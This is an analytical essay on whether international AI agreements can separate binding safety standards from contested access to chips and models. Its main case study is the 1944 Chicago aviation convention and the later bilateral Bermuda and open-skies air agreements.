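# Separating Binding Safety Standards from Disputed Access Rights in International AI Agreements

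## What it means to separate safety standards from access rights

States that negotiate over a powerful technology usually argue both about how to make it safe and about who may sell, buy or use it. They often come close to agreeing on safety while staying far apart on access. One solution is to bind every state to common safety rules and settle access separately, in another treaty or in deals between pairs of states. Governments did this for civil aviation in 1944, with a treaty that left out commercial rights. Anyone drafting an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) now faces the same choice.

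The *technical layer* of an agreement sets safety and technical standards and the means of checking them. The *access layer* determines who may enter a market or obtain a technology, its inputs or its benefits. A technical layer is *separable* if it can enter into force and operate even if the access layer fails.

### The two layers in AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists largely of its *weights*, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model produces useful output. Training is expensive, but the finished weights can be copied cheaply, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission. *Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models, or the amount of calculation they perform. Inside Privacy's *International AI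 Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary for lawyers, attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms and larger datasets. Compute is the easiest of the three to withhold because it depends on physical goods that cross borders.

A technical layer for frontier AI could contain:

- incident reporting, meaning a duty to tell other governments when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm
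- evaluation methods, meaning agreed tests for dangerous abilities, so that a result from one country's laboratory means something in another
- security of model weights against theft
- containment of systems under test, so that a model cannot reach outside networks while its developers are still finding out what it can do.

Companies already set safety standards for themselves. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a frontier safety framework, more than double the number a year before. These frameworks describe tests and precautions that the developers intend to carry out. Binding standards would make such measures mandatory and allow other states to check compliance.

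The access layer covers chip supply, renting compute from data centres abroad (cloud compute), permission to use AI models, the right of foreign AI firms to enter a market, and any sharing of the benefits. Suppliers and buyers disagree on these subjects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to state-of-the-art chips as both an incentive and a penalty, since states would join a safety regime to keep buying them. In February 2026, the newswire AAP carried a statement of the buyers' side, which included a call for "fair access to compute and data" for India and the Global South alongside safety.

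There is some evidence that the technical layer is the easier of the two for rivals to cooperate on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that research on verification and on shared protocols may suit cooperation between states such as the US and China. It notes that in the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that block unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety, included researchers from Berkeley, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, though they took part as individuals and did not commit any government.

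But technical work on safety can still carry risks. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that some safety techniques make models more capable, and that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear abilities involve information that states guard closely. US export controls on chips have affected cooperation between the two governments. Some rules, such as a limit on publishing model weights, do not fit into a single layer.

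### Legal forms of separation

The cleanest way to separate safety standards from access rights is to put them in two treaties, each with its own parties and conditions for entry into force. A state that joins the safety treaty but rejects the access treaty is still bound by the safety standards, and a collapse of the access talks has no legal effect on those standards.

A treaty with optional protocols comes close to this separation. A protocol is a supplementary treaty attached to a parent treaty, and parties to the parent may decline an optional protocol. Drafters would put the technical rules in the parent treaty and access rights in the protocol. They could also do the reverse, which would make safety the optional part. States have used protocols to add whole subjects to older treaties, as with the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty.

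A framework convention, such as the UN climate convention, states common aims and creates a standing conference of the parties, which negotiates the detailed duties later in annexes or protocols. The first text separates safety standards from access rights only if it already contains working safety standards and postpones access alone. The technical layer can then start while access is still unsettled.

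In the last form, the treaty contains technical rules but no access rules, so each state still decides for itself whom to supply and whom to admit. Pairs of states then strike their own deals, called the *bilateral fallback*. Leaving access out of the treaty requires the least negotiation. It probably also favours states with scarce goods or large markets, since they can deal with their partners one at a time.

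Safety standards and access rights may be assigned to separate institutions as well as separate texts. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposed bodies, sorts them into seven models and lists enforcing standards separately from distributing benefits or access. It leaves open whether AI needs a hybrid body with a dual mandate, like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

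None of these forms guarantees a separable technical layer. If a treaty puts safety rules in its main text and access rules in an annex, but lets states sign only after they have adopted the annex, any state able to block the annex can also block the safety rules. If the main text instead enters into force after thirty ratifications, regardless of whether the annex is adopted, the technical layer is legally separable. It could still be unable to operate if its inspectors depend on money or chip records that only the access layer would provide. Drafting also cannot prevent governments from delaying ratification until they have seen the access terms.

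### Why states tie issues together

*Linkage* means making agreement or compliance on one issue a condition of gains on another. Much of the linkage in the news in the 1970s came from governments using strength in one field to extract concessions in another. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) added a second motive, drawn from the theory of exchange. If one state cares more about safety and another more about supply, each can concede on the issue it values less, and both gain from a deal they could not have reached on either issue alone.

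*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding an issue to a negotiation can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. Subtracting an issue can have any of the same effects. Separating access rights from safety standards subtracts an issue, so whether it helps depends on what each party values.

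Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, follows the economist Giovanni Maggi in distinguishing three kinds of linkage. In negotiation linkage, governments negotiate several issues together. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which set up the World Trade Organization, members had to accept most of the agreements as a whole, including those on investment and intellectual property. In participation linkage, states use benefits or sanctions in one field to get other states to join an agreement in another. The European Union does this when it offers extra trade preferences to vulnerable developing countries that ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring. In enforcement linkage, states punish a breach in one field by acting in another, as when the European Union withdraws trade preferences over forced labour.

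Linking enforcement across two issues does not always strengthen it. When the issues are alike and independent, a threat covering both doubles the punishment, but it also doubles the temptation to cheat. Linkage helps when one issue has more enforcement power than it needs, which Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes as reallocating slack enforcement power. For example, if the threat of losing its chip supply is more than enough to keep a state to the chip agreement, the surplus can hold it to the safety rules. When the issues interact, results differ across models. Spagnolo finds that linkage weakens enforcement when the issues are complements, while work by Nuno Limão, in Conconi's account, finds that linkage can strengthen enforcement on both issues in that case.

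The best direct evidence for linkage comes from *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012), which compared successful and failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945. Offers of trade linkage substantially raised the chance of agreement. However, alliances usually involve a handful of states, and a safety treaty might involve nearly every state. Bargaining gets harder as the number of issues and parties grows, which Conconi gives as a reason why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones.

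### An example with three states

State A makes advanced chips and hosts the leading AI developers. State B has some developers of its own and buys part of its compute abroad. State C has no frontier developer and wants chips and models. Each state has an invented value for joining each layer, which represents its net gain or loss compared with staying out. A state signs any text whose total value to it is positive, and the access layer fails without State A because A is the supplier.

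| | Technical layer | Access layer | Both as a package |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | | | |
| State A | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| State B | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| State C | +1 | +5 | +6 |
| **Case 2** | | | |
| State A | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| State B | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| State C | −1 | +5 | +4 |

In Case 1 the package fails because A would lose 2 by signing it. If the layers are separated, all three states sign the technical one, including A, whose developers the safety rules most need to cover. Adding access rights along with a payment to A could in principle do better still. B and C together gain 7 from access and A loses 6, so a payment of between 6 and 7 would leave all three better off than with safety rules alone. Conconi notes that governments rarely make such payments.

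Only two numbers change in Case 2. Access is now a smaller burden for A, and the safety rules burden C more than it gains by joining them. All three states sign the package. If the layers are separated, A rejects the access text, and C then has no reason to accept the technical one.

If a state values the technical layer at *t* and access at *a*, separating them gains the state's participation when *t* > 0 and *t* + *a* < 0, and loses it when *t* < 0 and *t* + *a* > 0.

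A bilateral deal might bring C back. Suppose A offers C a limited supply of chips on condition that C joins the technical layer, and the deal raises C's payoff by 2 and lowers A's payoff by 1. C then gains 1 overall by joining, so it signs. A ends with 3, compared with 2 under the package, and C ends with 1, compared with 4. The texts are separate, but a private contract still links access to safety, on terms that suit the supplier. Whether A makes the offer depends on how much C's absence would hurt A, which the fixed payoffs here don't capture.

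### What the simple arithmetic leaves out

The example also ignores free-riding. Safer AI in one country benefits its neighbours even if they have signed no agreement, whereas a supplier can withhold chips from non-members. *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) models this combination, using pollution control as the benefit open to all and shared research as the benefit open only to members. Linking the two can bring more states into pollution control, but the linked agreement never has more members than the research agreement would have had alone, and it may have fewer. States therefore choose linkage only if the gain from wider pollution control exceeds the loss from a smaller research club. The model assumes that states are identical, which is plainly not true of AI.

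Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, distinguish the freedom to link issues from a *tie-in*, a rule that forbids agreements on one issue alone. They model three identical countries that trade with and pollute one another. In one version, each country's payoff is 0.722 under full cooperation, but a country that quits only the environmental agreement gets 0.742, and the others cannot profitably retaliate. A tie-in preserves the joint agreement by ruling out this partial withdrawal.

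With less trade at stake and different environmental costs, the tie-in undermines cooperation. Full cooperation gives each country 0.907, but a country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923, because it loses little trade and still benefits from its neighbours' environmental restraint. Without a tie-in, the other two could respond by dropping their environmental agreement and keeping their trade bloc. They would do slightly better than before, and the deserter would fall to 0.859, so it would not leave. The tie-in prevents this response because the other two cannot drop one agreement and keep the other. A state with its own chip industry might be in the deserter's position under an AI package.

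Conconi and Perroni tried 190 combinations of values. The tie-in mattered in 37% of them, and in about nine in ten of those cases it saved the joint agreement. These are shares of points on a grid, not of real negotiations. Under another standard bargaining rule, the tie-in made no difference in either example above. Conconi and Perroni conclude that tie-ins suit problems that are small relative to the trade at stake, and are more likely to obstruct agreement on something as large as climate change. If safety rules for frontier AI prove costly, their conclusion favours separation.

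The order of negotiations also matters. Conconi describes a model by Brian Copeland in which exporters of polluting goods want free trade settled before talks on pollution begin, because an existing trade deal strengthens their position. C in Case 1 has a similar reason to delay signing the technical layer. The layer is worth signing on its own, but A wants C's signature, and C would have less to trade for chips after giving it. States that seek access may therefore resist separation even when they don't object to the safety rules.

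### Three questions for each case

Judging whether the technical layer survived alone requires knowing whether the rules operated and whether the states with the most dangerous or most widely used technology had joined, not just when the rules entered into force.

Where an agreement left access unsettled, pairs of states may have struck their own deals, a supplier may have imposed its own terms, or access may have stayed unsettled. The difference can be large for a state with little to sell, such as C in Case 2, whose outcome is 4 under the package and 1 under the bilateral deal.

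Whether safety standards are separate from access rights in practice depends on why states comply. Some rules serve the interests of the states that follow them, and outside audits or inspections can support compliance with others. But states may also obey technical standards mainly because they fear losing a market or a supplier, even when the standards appear to work on their own. In that case, the texts separate standards from access, but enforcement still depends on the link between them.

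## Chicago, 1944: the aviation treaty that left out commercial rights

Delegates from 54 states negotiated the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), the treaty that governs civil aviation, in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944. The United States called the conference during the war so that airlines would have rules and routes when the fighting stopped. The delegates agreed on most technical questions but not on which airlines could fly where. They put the basic law and the technical machinery into the Convention, and the commercial rights into separate agreements that no state had to sign. The Convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation's technical standards.

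The war had left the United States with a large stock of transport planes, while British factories had concentrated on fighters and bombers. American delegates pointed out that only their country could start services at once, according to Papers Past's *Aviation Conference*, a newspaper report from the conference's first days. But Britain and the Commonwealth controlled many of the places where long-distance flights had to land, so American airlines needed permission from the governments that most feared their competition.

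The Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia declined to attend. According to the Soviet news agency, Moscow objected to the invitations sent to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland.

### The four plans

The conference began with four draft proposals. All the main delegations accepted that the world needed common technical standards, since a pilot landing abroad has to recognise the signals. They disagreed about how much power a new international authority should have over the commercial side of aviation.

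The US plan limited the authority to technical and consultative work. States would open their routes to one another's airlines through a general agreement, and no international body would divide up the traffic.

The British plan gave the authority wide discretion to allocate routes, fix fares and set frequencies (the number of flights on a route). Britain suggested dividing services roughly in proportion to the traffic boarding in each country. Sand, Lyon and Pratt, in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*, explain this as a defence against overwhelming American competition, at least until British airlines recovered from wartime neglect.

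Canada proposed an authority with similar powers but wanted the treaty to include formulas that limited the authority's discretion. The authority would also license international airlines, much as the US Civil Aeronautics Board licensed American ones. Clarence Howe, who led the Canadian delegation, argued that open routes without a regulator would bring either unbridled competition or domination by a few countries.

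Australia and New Zealand wanted a single airline, owned by all nations, to run the world's main routes. National airlines would then have had no commercial rights to seek on those routes. The committee responsible for the convention rejected this plan early, which left the American, British and Canadian drafts.

### The five freedoms

Most of the argument that followed was about the *freedoms of the air*, the numbered rights an airline may be given to cross, land in or carry traffic to and from another state. A Canadian draft of March 1944 had set out four of them. The *International Air Transport Agreement* (1944), one of the texts that came out of the conference, lists five for scheduled services:

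1. flying across a state's territory without landing
2. landing there for non-traffic purposes, such as refuelling or repairs
3. putting down passengers, mail and cargo brought from the airline's home state
4. taking on passengers, mail and cargo bound for the home state
5. carrying passengers, mail and cargo between that state and any other state in the agreement.

The first two freedoms of the air allow an airline to pass through a country, and the other three allow it to carry commercial traffic. The fifth covers traffic between two foreign countries.

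Suppose an American airline flies a full 40-seat aircraft from New York to Cairo, stopping in London and Rome. Fifteen passengers get off in London, another 15 get off in Rome, and 10 stay on to Cairo. With only the first four freedoms, the plane leaves London with 15 empty seats and Rome with 30. The fifth freedom lets the airline sell those seats, which may decide whether the route makes money. However, a British airline flying from London to Rome may lose up to 15 passengers to each American flight.

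The American and British delegations both accepted that this right needed limits, so that airlines based along a route would have a reasonable chance to compete, but they could not agree on the formula. If each country's share of flights depended on the traffic boarding at home, passengers picked up in London would not entitle an American airline to any extra flights. The Americans thought such limits would stifle the long routes.

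### From closed talks to separate agreements

When the open committee meetings made no progress, the conference suspended them. From 12 to 20 November the American, British and Canadian delegations met almost continuously in private. They then presented a partial draft "without committing themselves", according to the introduction to the official proceedings, which ICAO hosts.

The draft shows how much Britain and Canada had changed their positions. The new authority would no longer allocate routes or set fares, and its power over flight frequencies had not been decided. Associations of airlines would set fares in each region. A board of seven states could recommend changes, and if the airlines ignored it, the board could set its own rates unless a state concerned disapproved. Britain was now willing to give up a strong regulator, but only in return for rules on traffic and capacity that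 the United States would not accept. The fifth freedom was still unsettled.

Roosevelt complained to Churchill on 21 November that the British limits would put a "dead hand" on the great air routes. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's (1944) summary of his telegram, Churchill replied the next day and blamed the dispute on new proposals introduced after an agreement of 17 November. He suggested that if the United States could not confirm that agreement, the conference should settle the points not in dispute and postpone the rest.

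In his answer of 24 November, also summarised by the Churchill Archives Centre, Roosevelt warned of serious repercussions if the conference failed. He added that Congress would soon vote on lend-lease, the programme that supplied Britain during the war, and would not be in a generous mood. This attempt to use lend-lease as leverage failed, even though Britain depended heavily on American supplies. Churchill may have doubted that Congress would harm a wartime ally over airline routes.

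The United States then proposed putting the freedoms in separate agreements that states could sign if they wished to exchange them. This allowed the delegates to finish the Convention without settling the fifth freedom.

The technical side also faced a crisis the day before the conference was due to close, when the delegates elected 21 states to an interim council and India did not win a seat. Britain might have withdrawn its support for the agreements, and other Commonwealth members might have followed. Norway offered India its place, and Cuba then gave up its seat so that Norway could stay. The dispute had nothing to do with routes or fares, so excluding commercial rights had not removed every threat to the Convention.

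### What the delegates produced

On 7 December every delegation except Liberia's signed the Final Act, which recorded the conference's results. Its appendices contained four agreements and a set of draft technical annexes.

The Convention's 96 articles modernised the basic law of the air, replaced the Paris Convention of 1919 and provided ICAO's constitution. The Convention needed 26 ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 4 April 1947.

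The conference organisers had expected that ratifying a full convention might take three years, so the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (1944) set up a provisional organisation "of a technical and advisory nature". It started work on 6 June 1945, which meant that technical cooperation could begin six months after the conference, while governments were still considering the permanent treaty.

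The draft annexes ran to 188 pages and covered subjects such as airworthiness, air traffic control, communications and licensing. Ten subcommittees wrote them in a few weeks, while the argument over routes continued elsewhere. The annexes bind states less strictly than the Convention's articles, but airlines and governments around the world used the drafts as a guide even before ICAO existed.

The remaining two agreements dealt with access. States exchange the first two freedoms under the International Air Services Transit Agreement and all five under the International Air Transport Agreement. The Final Act also recommended a model text for deals between pairs of states.

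Both access agreements depend legally on the Convention. Under the *International Air Services Transit Agreement* (1944), only members of ICAO can join, airlines must use their rights in accordance with the Convention, and the agreement lasts only as long as the Convention does. The Transport Agreement has the same conditions. The Convention does not depend on either agreement, so the technical rules would remain in force even if every state left both. This makes the technical layer separable in the sense used here.

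### Closed skies by default

Under Article 1 of the Convention, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. The wording is almost the same as in the 1919 treaty. Article 6 applies this principle to airlines by barring scheduled international services from flying over or into a state's territory without that state's permission.

Article 5 is more generous to unscheduled flights, such as private and charter flights, and gives them a right of passage. According to the French text of the Convention published by LegaCarta, a database of trade treaties, a state may still impose whatever conditions it considers desirable on unscheduled flights that pick up or drop off paying traffic in its territory.

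The Transit Agreement, not the Chicago Convention, grants scheduled airlines the first two freedoms. Article 6 of the Convention requires a state's permission for scheduled flights over its territory as well as into it. A state can refuse to join the Transit Agreement, or leave it on one year's notice, and remain a full member of ICAO. People often attribute the two freedoms to the Convention, probably because Article 5 grants similar rights to non-scheduled flights, or because the conference produced both texts on the same day.

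The failure to agree on access therefore left each country's airspace closed to foreign scheduled services until its government agreed otherwise. This made the Convention much easier to sign. Britain could accept common rules on airworthiness and air traffic control without admitting any American flights, and the United States kept the same control over its own airports. Neither gave up any bargaining power over routes by joining the technical treaty. Most governments still had a reason to negotiate, because if a state refused all foreign airlines, other states could keep its airlines out.

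AI has no such default, because companies can usually sell chips or offer models abroad unless a government stops them. If access talks failed, the existing patchwork of export controls and market rules would stay in place. The bargaining positions also differ. In 1944 the country with the strongest industry wanted access to other countries' territory, whereas in AI, states without frontier developers want access to chips and models held elsewhere. Many of these states have nothing as valuable as a landing site to withhold in return, though some have large markets that foreign AI companies want to enter.

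### Who accepted the access agreements

The numbers of parties to the three texts soon diverged. The 1960 figures come from Sand and colleagues, and the current ones from ICAO's lists.

| | Convention | Transit Agreement | Transport Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Basic air law, technical cooperation, ICAO | First two freedoms | All five freedoms |
| Entry into force | 4 April 1947 | 30 January 1945 | 8 February 1945 |
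| Parties, end of 1960 | 83 | 55 | 11 |
| Parties on ICAO's current list | 193 | 135 | 11 |

ICAO's list of parties to the treaty, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, includes almost every state. The Soviet Union still had not joined in 1960, so the technical standards also took decades to reach some major aviation powers.

The Transit Agreement had 36 acceptances by the end of June 1947. It has grown steadily since then, but it still does not cover some of the most important airspace in the world. ICAO's current list of parties, *International Air Services Transit Agreement*, does not include Russia, Indonesia or Saudi Arabia. The agreement binds China only for Hong Kong and Macao. Brazil joined only in July 2022. Canada, whose own draft had included the right of transit, accepted the agreement in February 1945 and left it in November 1988.

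Russia, Canada and China are three of the four largest countries by area, and many long air routes cross them. Their governments can charge for the right to fly over or trade it for something else, which would be harder if they had already granted that right to every other member of an agreement. The states that matter most to a general agreement on transit may therefore have the least reason to join.

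Even members keep a good deal of control. They may choose the route and airports a foreign airline uses, impose reasonable charges, and refuse airlines that are not owned and controlled by nationals of a member state. Sand and colleagues doubted that an agreement any state could leave on a year's notice was a solid basis for permanent routes, but few members have left.

The Transport Agreement never attracted more than 17 states. The Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *International Air Transport Agreement*, does not list Britain or Canada among the signatories. The United States, the agreement's main sponsor, realised that most states would not accept free competition on these terms. It gave notice of withdrawal on 25 July 1946 and ceased to be a party a year later. Around 1960, Sand and colleagues were calling the agreement virtually a "dead letter". ICAO's *International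 Air Transport Agreement* now lists Bolivia, Burundi, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Ethiopia, Greece, Honduras, Liberia, the Netherlands, Paraguay and Türkiye. Greece and Türkiye have reservations on the fifth freedom.

Those reservations are a reason to doubt that the fifth freedom was the whole problem. The agreement allowed any state to opt out of it and exchange only the other four. The Netherlands did so in January 1945, then reversed its decision in September. Britain could also have opted out, but it still did not join. The agreement set no general limit on the frequency of flights and gave no regulator control over fares, so an American airline could have flown between New York and London as often as it liked. Britain objected to unlimited competition even on ordinary routes like this between two countries. The official account treats the fifth freedom as the centre of the dispute, and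 it probably was the point on which the talks broke down.

### Designed or salvaged?

There is some evidence that the separation was planned. The US draft limited the new authority to technical and consultative work from the start, and the conference assigned technical standards to a separate committee. In its invitation, which ICAO reproduces, the United States had already acknowledged "some diversity of opinion" about economic powers. On the second day Lord Swinton, who led the British delegation, doubted that the delegates could negotiate a treaty at the conference. He expected governments to make bilateral agreements in the meantime, guided by shared principles.

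Some American officials were content with that prospect. L. Welch Pogue, chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, thought access to the American market gave the United States a bargaining advantage that it should not waste on a general agreement full of restrictions.

The evidence against this view is stronger. The British and Canadian plans put routes and fares under the same authority as technical standards. The United States opposed such an authority but still wanted a general exchange of commercial rights. As late as 20 November, the three delegations presented their compromise as part of a section of the convention itself. Havel and Sanchez (2014) write in *The Foundations of Public International Aviation Law* that the United States sought a relatively free market but failed to get it, and that the negotiators cut the Convention's scope back to technical coordination.

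The division of labour among the committees was planned, but the delegates separated standards from commercial rights in law to salvage an agreement after the talks on routes collapsed. They could do this because a separate committee had kept working on standards and had something nearly finished for them to sign. If the technical experts had waited for a settlement on commercial rights, Churchill's suggestion to keep the common ground and adjourn the rest would have been much less useful.

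Roosevelt died in April 1945 believing the conference had failed. He had wanted a general commercial agreement because he thought economic rivalry between the wars had helped cause the Second World War. In his opening message he had warned the delegates against great blocs of closed air, "tracing in the sky the conditions of future wars". The Convention confirmed every state's right to close its air to foreign airlines, and few governments had joined the agreement meant to open it.

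The introduction to the proceedings, which the US government published in 1948, calls the idea that the conference failed an "entirely false impression" and ranks it among the most successful ever held. This was hardly a neutral assessment, since the US government had organised the conference. It was right about the technical work, which guided practice around the world within a few years, but the conference achieved less on commercial rights. By 1948, the United States had left the Transport Agreement, and governments were negotiating routes bilaterally.

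## Bermuda, 1946: how pairs of states traded the air routes

The Chicago Final Act recommended a standard form for bilateral agreements, but the form had no rules on fares or the number of flights, the subjects that had divided the United States and Britain. The two governments settled both in Bermuda in February 1946. Other states copied their agreement for decades, and states still usually exchange air routes through bilateral deals.

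### The standard form

The United States and Ireland completed a deal on 3 February 1945, less than two months after the conference. Their *Agreement between the United States of America and Ireland* (1945), printed in the US Statutes at Large, cites the Chicago recommendation. Its articles contain the general conditions, and an annex sets out the routes. The main conditions are:

- each government chooses its own airlines for the routes, and the other must let them operate if they meet its normal requirements
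- foreign airlines pay no more for airports than local airlines on similar services
- each government accepts the other's certificates for aircraft and crews
- either government may refuse an airline if it is not satisfied that nationals of the two countries own and control it
- either government may end the agreement on one year's notice.

The annex let American airlines land at Shannon and fly on to countries beyond. Irish airlines received rights in the United States on routes the governments would choose later. Ireland also secured a rule that every transatlantic flight on these routes, eastbound or westbound, had to stop at Shannon.

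With the general conditions already drafted, two governments only had to bargain over the annex. But Britain still wanted rules on fares and capacity.

### The Bermuda agreement, clause by clause

The Bermuda conference opened on 15 January 1946. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American draft had two parts. The first followed the Chicago form, and the Americans expected little argument over it. The second listed the routes they wanted. By 26 January the committee on rates and traffic had essentially agreed on everything except the routes. The two governments signed the agreement on 11 February, and it took effect the same day.

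The *Final Act of the Civil Aviation Conference* (1946), which the UK Foreign Office published with the agreement, lists seven routes for British airlines and thirteen for American ones. Each route lists possible stops, any of which an airline could skip. On one route, an American airline could start from New York or any of six other cities, cross the Atlantic by way of Gander or Shannon, land in London or Prestwick, and continue as far as Calcutta. A British airline could fly from London through New York and San Francisco and across the Pacific to Singapore. Changing a stop in the other country required consultation, but a government could change a stop in a third country by giving notice, and the other government could then object.

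Each government could designate one or more airlines for a route. The other government had to give them permission "without undue delay", subject to the same tests of fitness and ownership as in the Irish agreement.

Airlines would set fares at conferences of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), their trade body, and both governments had to approve the results. The US Civil Aeronautics Board promised to accept this arrangement for one year. Airlines had to file a new fare at least 30 days before it took effect, and a government that disliked it had 15 days to object. If talks failed, the objecting government could block the service at that fare. This veto would end once Congress gave the Board power over international fares. After that, a disputed fare could take effect provisionally unless the airline's own government suspended it. Congress did not grant such a power until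 1972.

The agreement let airlines decide how many flights to operate, and the governments could review the results afterwards against general principles. Each service had to be mainly for carrying traffic between the airline's own country and the places that traffic was going. An airline could also carry passengers between two foreign countries, a right called the fifth freedom, as long as its capacity was reasonably related to demand along the whole route.

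For example, an American airline flying from New York to Rome through London might add a second daily flight that carried five passengers from New York and 35 from London. Britain could then complain that the new flight existed mainly to carry London traffic. The airline would also need Italy's permission, since Britain and the United States could not grant landing rights in Italy.

The agreement provided only weak means of settling such complaints. If consultation failed, the dispute went to ICAO's provisional predecessor for an advisory report. Lord Swinton, who had led the British delegation at Chicago, asked in the House of Lords for a tribunal that could bind both sides. The aviation minister, Lord Winster, replied that there were full provisions for consultation (Hansard, 1946).

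### What each side conceded

Britain gave up its demand to fix capacity in advance. Winster told the Lords that fixing it from estimates of future traffic was "beset with practical difficulties", and that a review afterwards served the same principle. Britain also accepted the fifth freedom on the named routes, though it had refused to accept it in a general agreement.

The United States accepted control over fares, including a system in which competing airlines set prices together. It also accepted capacity principles that it had resisted at Chicago, although their wording left its airlines considerable freedom in how much capacity to offer. In return it gained commercial rights at airports in British territory that had been built partly with American money, and an outline agreement on the civil use of leased military bases.

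Britain was in a weak negotiating position because it badly needed a large American loan that Congress had not yet approved. The agreement did not mention the loan, but British ministers had good reason to avoid a quarrel that might upset Congress.

The two governments could compromise more easily in Bermuda than in Chicago because each knew what it was exchanging. A concession on the route through London did not oblige Britain to make the same concession to every other state. The United States could accept fare controls on British routes without accepting a world regulator. The Convention also helped, because the Bermuda agreement used the Convention's definition of territory, which included colonies, and relied on its institutions to register the agreement and advise on disputes.

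President Truman welcomed the agreement on 26 February as a sign that difficult problems in specialised fields "can be worked out separately" (Truman Library, 1946).

### The general agreement that never came

Both governments still expected a general agreement on routes. They promised to amend the Bermuda agreement to match any multilateral air convention that later bound them both.

The provisional organisation worked on a general text in 1946. ICAO's first assembly took up the subject in May 1947 and called a special commission, which met in Geneva that November. Truxal (2019), in *Airspace sovereignty in the Chicago Regime*, reports that the 30 states that attended failed to agree on capacity and the fifth freedom, the same subjects as in 1944. The commission affirmed that states alone could decide on route agreements. Truxal quotes the lawyer D. Goedhuis, who blamed governments for thinking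 only of their own airlines' short-term interests.

Bermuda may have contributed to this failure. Once governments had a workable model for bilateral deals, they lost little by rejecting a multilateral agreement. A state that disliked the proposed rule on the fifth freedom could negotiate better terms with the partners it cared about.

Governments did not open another broad agreement on routes for signature until 2001. The Multilateral Agreement on the Liberalization of International Air Transportation lets members' airlines choose their own routes, capacity and fares, and relaxes the usual rule on ownership. It attracted only seven signatories at first, and few states have joined since. The United States founded it with Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, all of which already had liberal agreements with the United States. The treaty therefore mostly combined existing deals and did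 little to win over reluctant states.

Meanwhile the bilateral system kept growing. The United States used the Bermuda agreement as a model for later ones. Truxal cites an estimate of more than 3,000 bilateral agreements now in force. ICAO's 193 members could form 18,528 pairs, so most pairs of states have no agreement. Many have too little traffic to need one.

### From Bermuda II to open skies

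By the 1970s Britain thought American airlines carried too much of the traffic between the two countries. In June 1976 it gave the twelve months' notice required to end the 1946 agreement. The two governments signed a replacement, known as Bermuda II, in July 1977.

Bermuda II was more restrictive. It allowed only one airline from each country on most routes, cut back American fifth-freedom rights and let governments challenge planned increases in North Atlantic capacity. In its later form, it allowed only two airlines from each country to fly between the United States and London's Heathrow airport.

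Bermuda II looked likely to become a model for other countries, as its predecessor had. In Moursy's account, the United States considered it protectionist and reacted by extending its domestic deregulation policy to international routes. Other governments showed their hostility at an ICAO conference in 1980.

IATA's control of fares was also weakening. *Beyond the bilateral paradigm* (2017), by the airports' trade association ACI, attributes this to competition from Asian airlines such as Singapore International Airlines and Thai Airways, which offered better service at lower prices. By 1979 IATA had to let its members opt out of agreed fares.

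In 1992 the US government defined a new kind of bilateral agreement, called *open skies*, and signed the first one with the Netherlands. These agreements remove most limits on routes, capacity and fares. By 2019 the United States had signed more than 125 of them. The table compares them with the two Bermuda agreements.

| | Bermuda I (1946) | Bermuda II (1977) | US open skies (from 1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
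| Routes | Named in an annex | Named, with fewer fifth-freedom rights for American airlines | Any route between the two countries and beyond |
| Airlines | One or more per country on each route | One per country on most routes | Any number |
| Capacity | Airlines decide, governments review afterwards | Governments can challenge some increases in advance | Airlines decide |
| Fares | Airlines agree them through IATA, both governments approve | Both governments approve | Airlines decide, unless both governments object |
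| Ownership | Nationals of either country | Nationals of the airline's home country | Nationals of the airline's home country |

The European Union then replaced many of these deals with a single agreement. In 2002 its Court of Justice ruled that ownership clauses in several members' agreements with the United States broke EU law because they discriminated against airlines from other member states. Under the French agreement, for example, a German-owned airline based in Paris could lose the right to fly to New York.

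The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 2007 that took effect the following year. It allows any EU airline to fly from any city in the EU to any city in the United States, and it ended the Heathrow restrictions. Sixty-two years after the Bermuda meeting, British and American airlines had roughly the freedom that the United States had wanted in 1944.

### What liberalisation changed

Several economists have measured the effects of looser agreements. Their results also give some idea of what the older restrictions cost.

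In *Competition Regimes and Air Transport Costs*, Micco and Serebrisky (2006) studied the cost of bringing imports into the United States by air. The United States had signed open skies agreements with only some trading partners, and at different times, so Micco and Serebrisky could compare costs before and after an agreement. An agreement reduced air transport costs by about 9% and raised the share of imports arriving by air by about 7%. The cost reduction appeared only for rich and upper-middle-income partners.

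In a 2008 working paper, *Liberalization of Air Transport Services and Passenger Traffic*, Piermartini and Rousová scored agreements for openness and compared passenger traffic between pairs of countries in a sample of 184. They controlled for other influences on traffic, such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them. Among pairs with a direct service, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of openness was associated with about 30% more passenger traffic.

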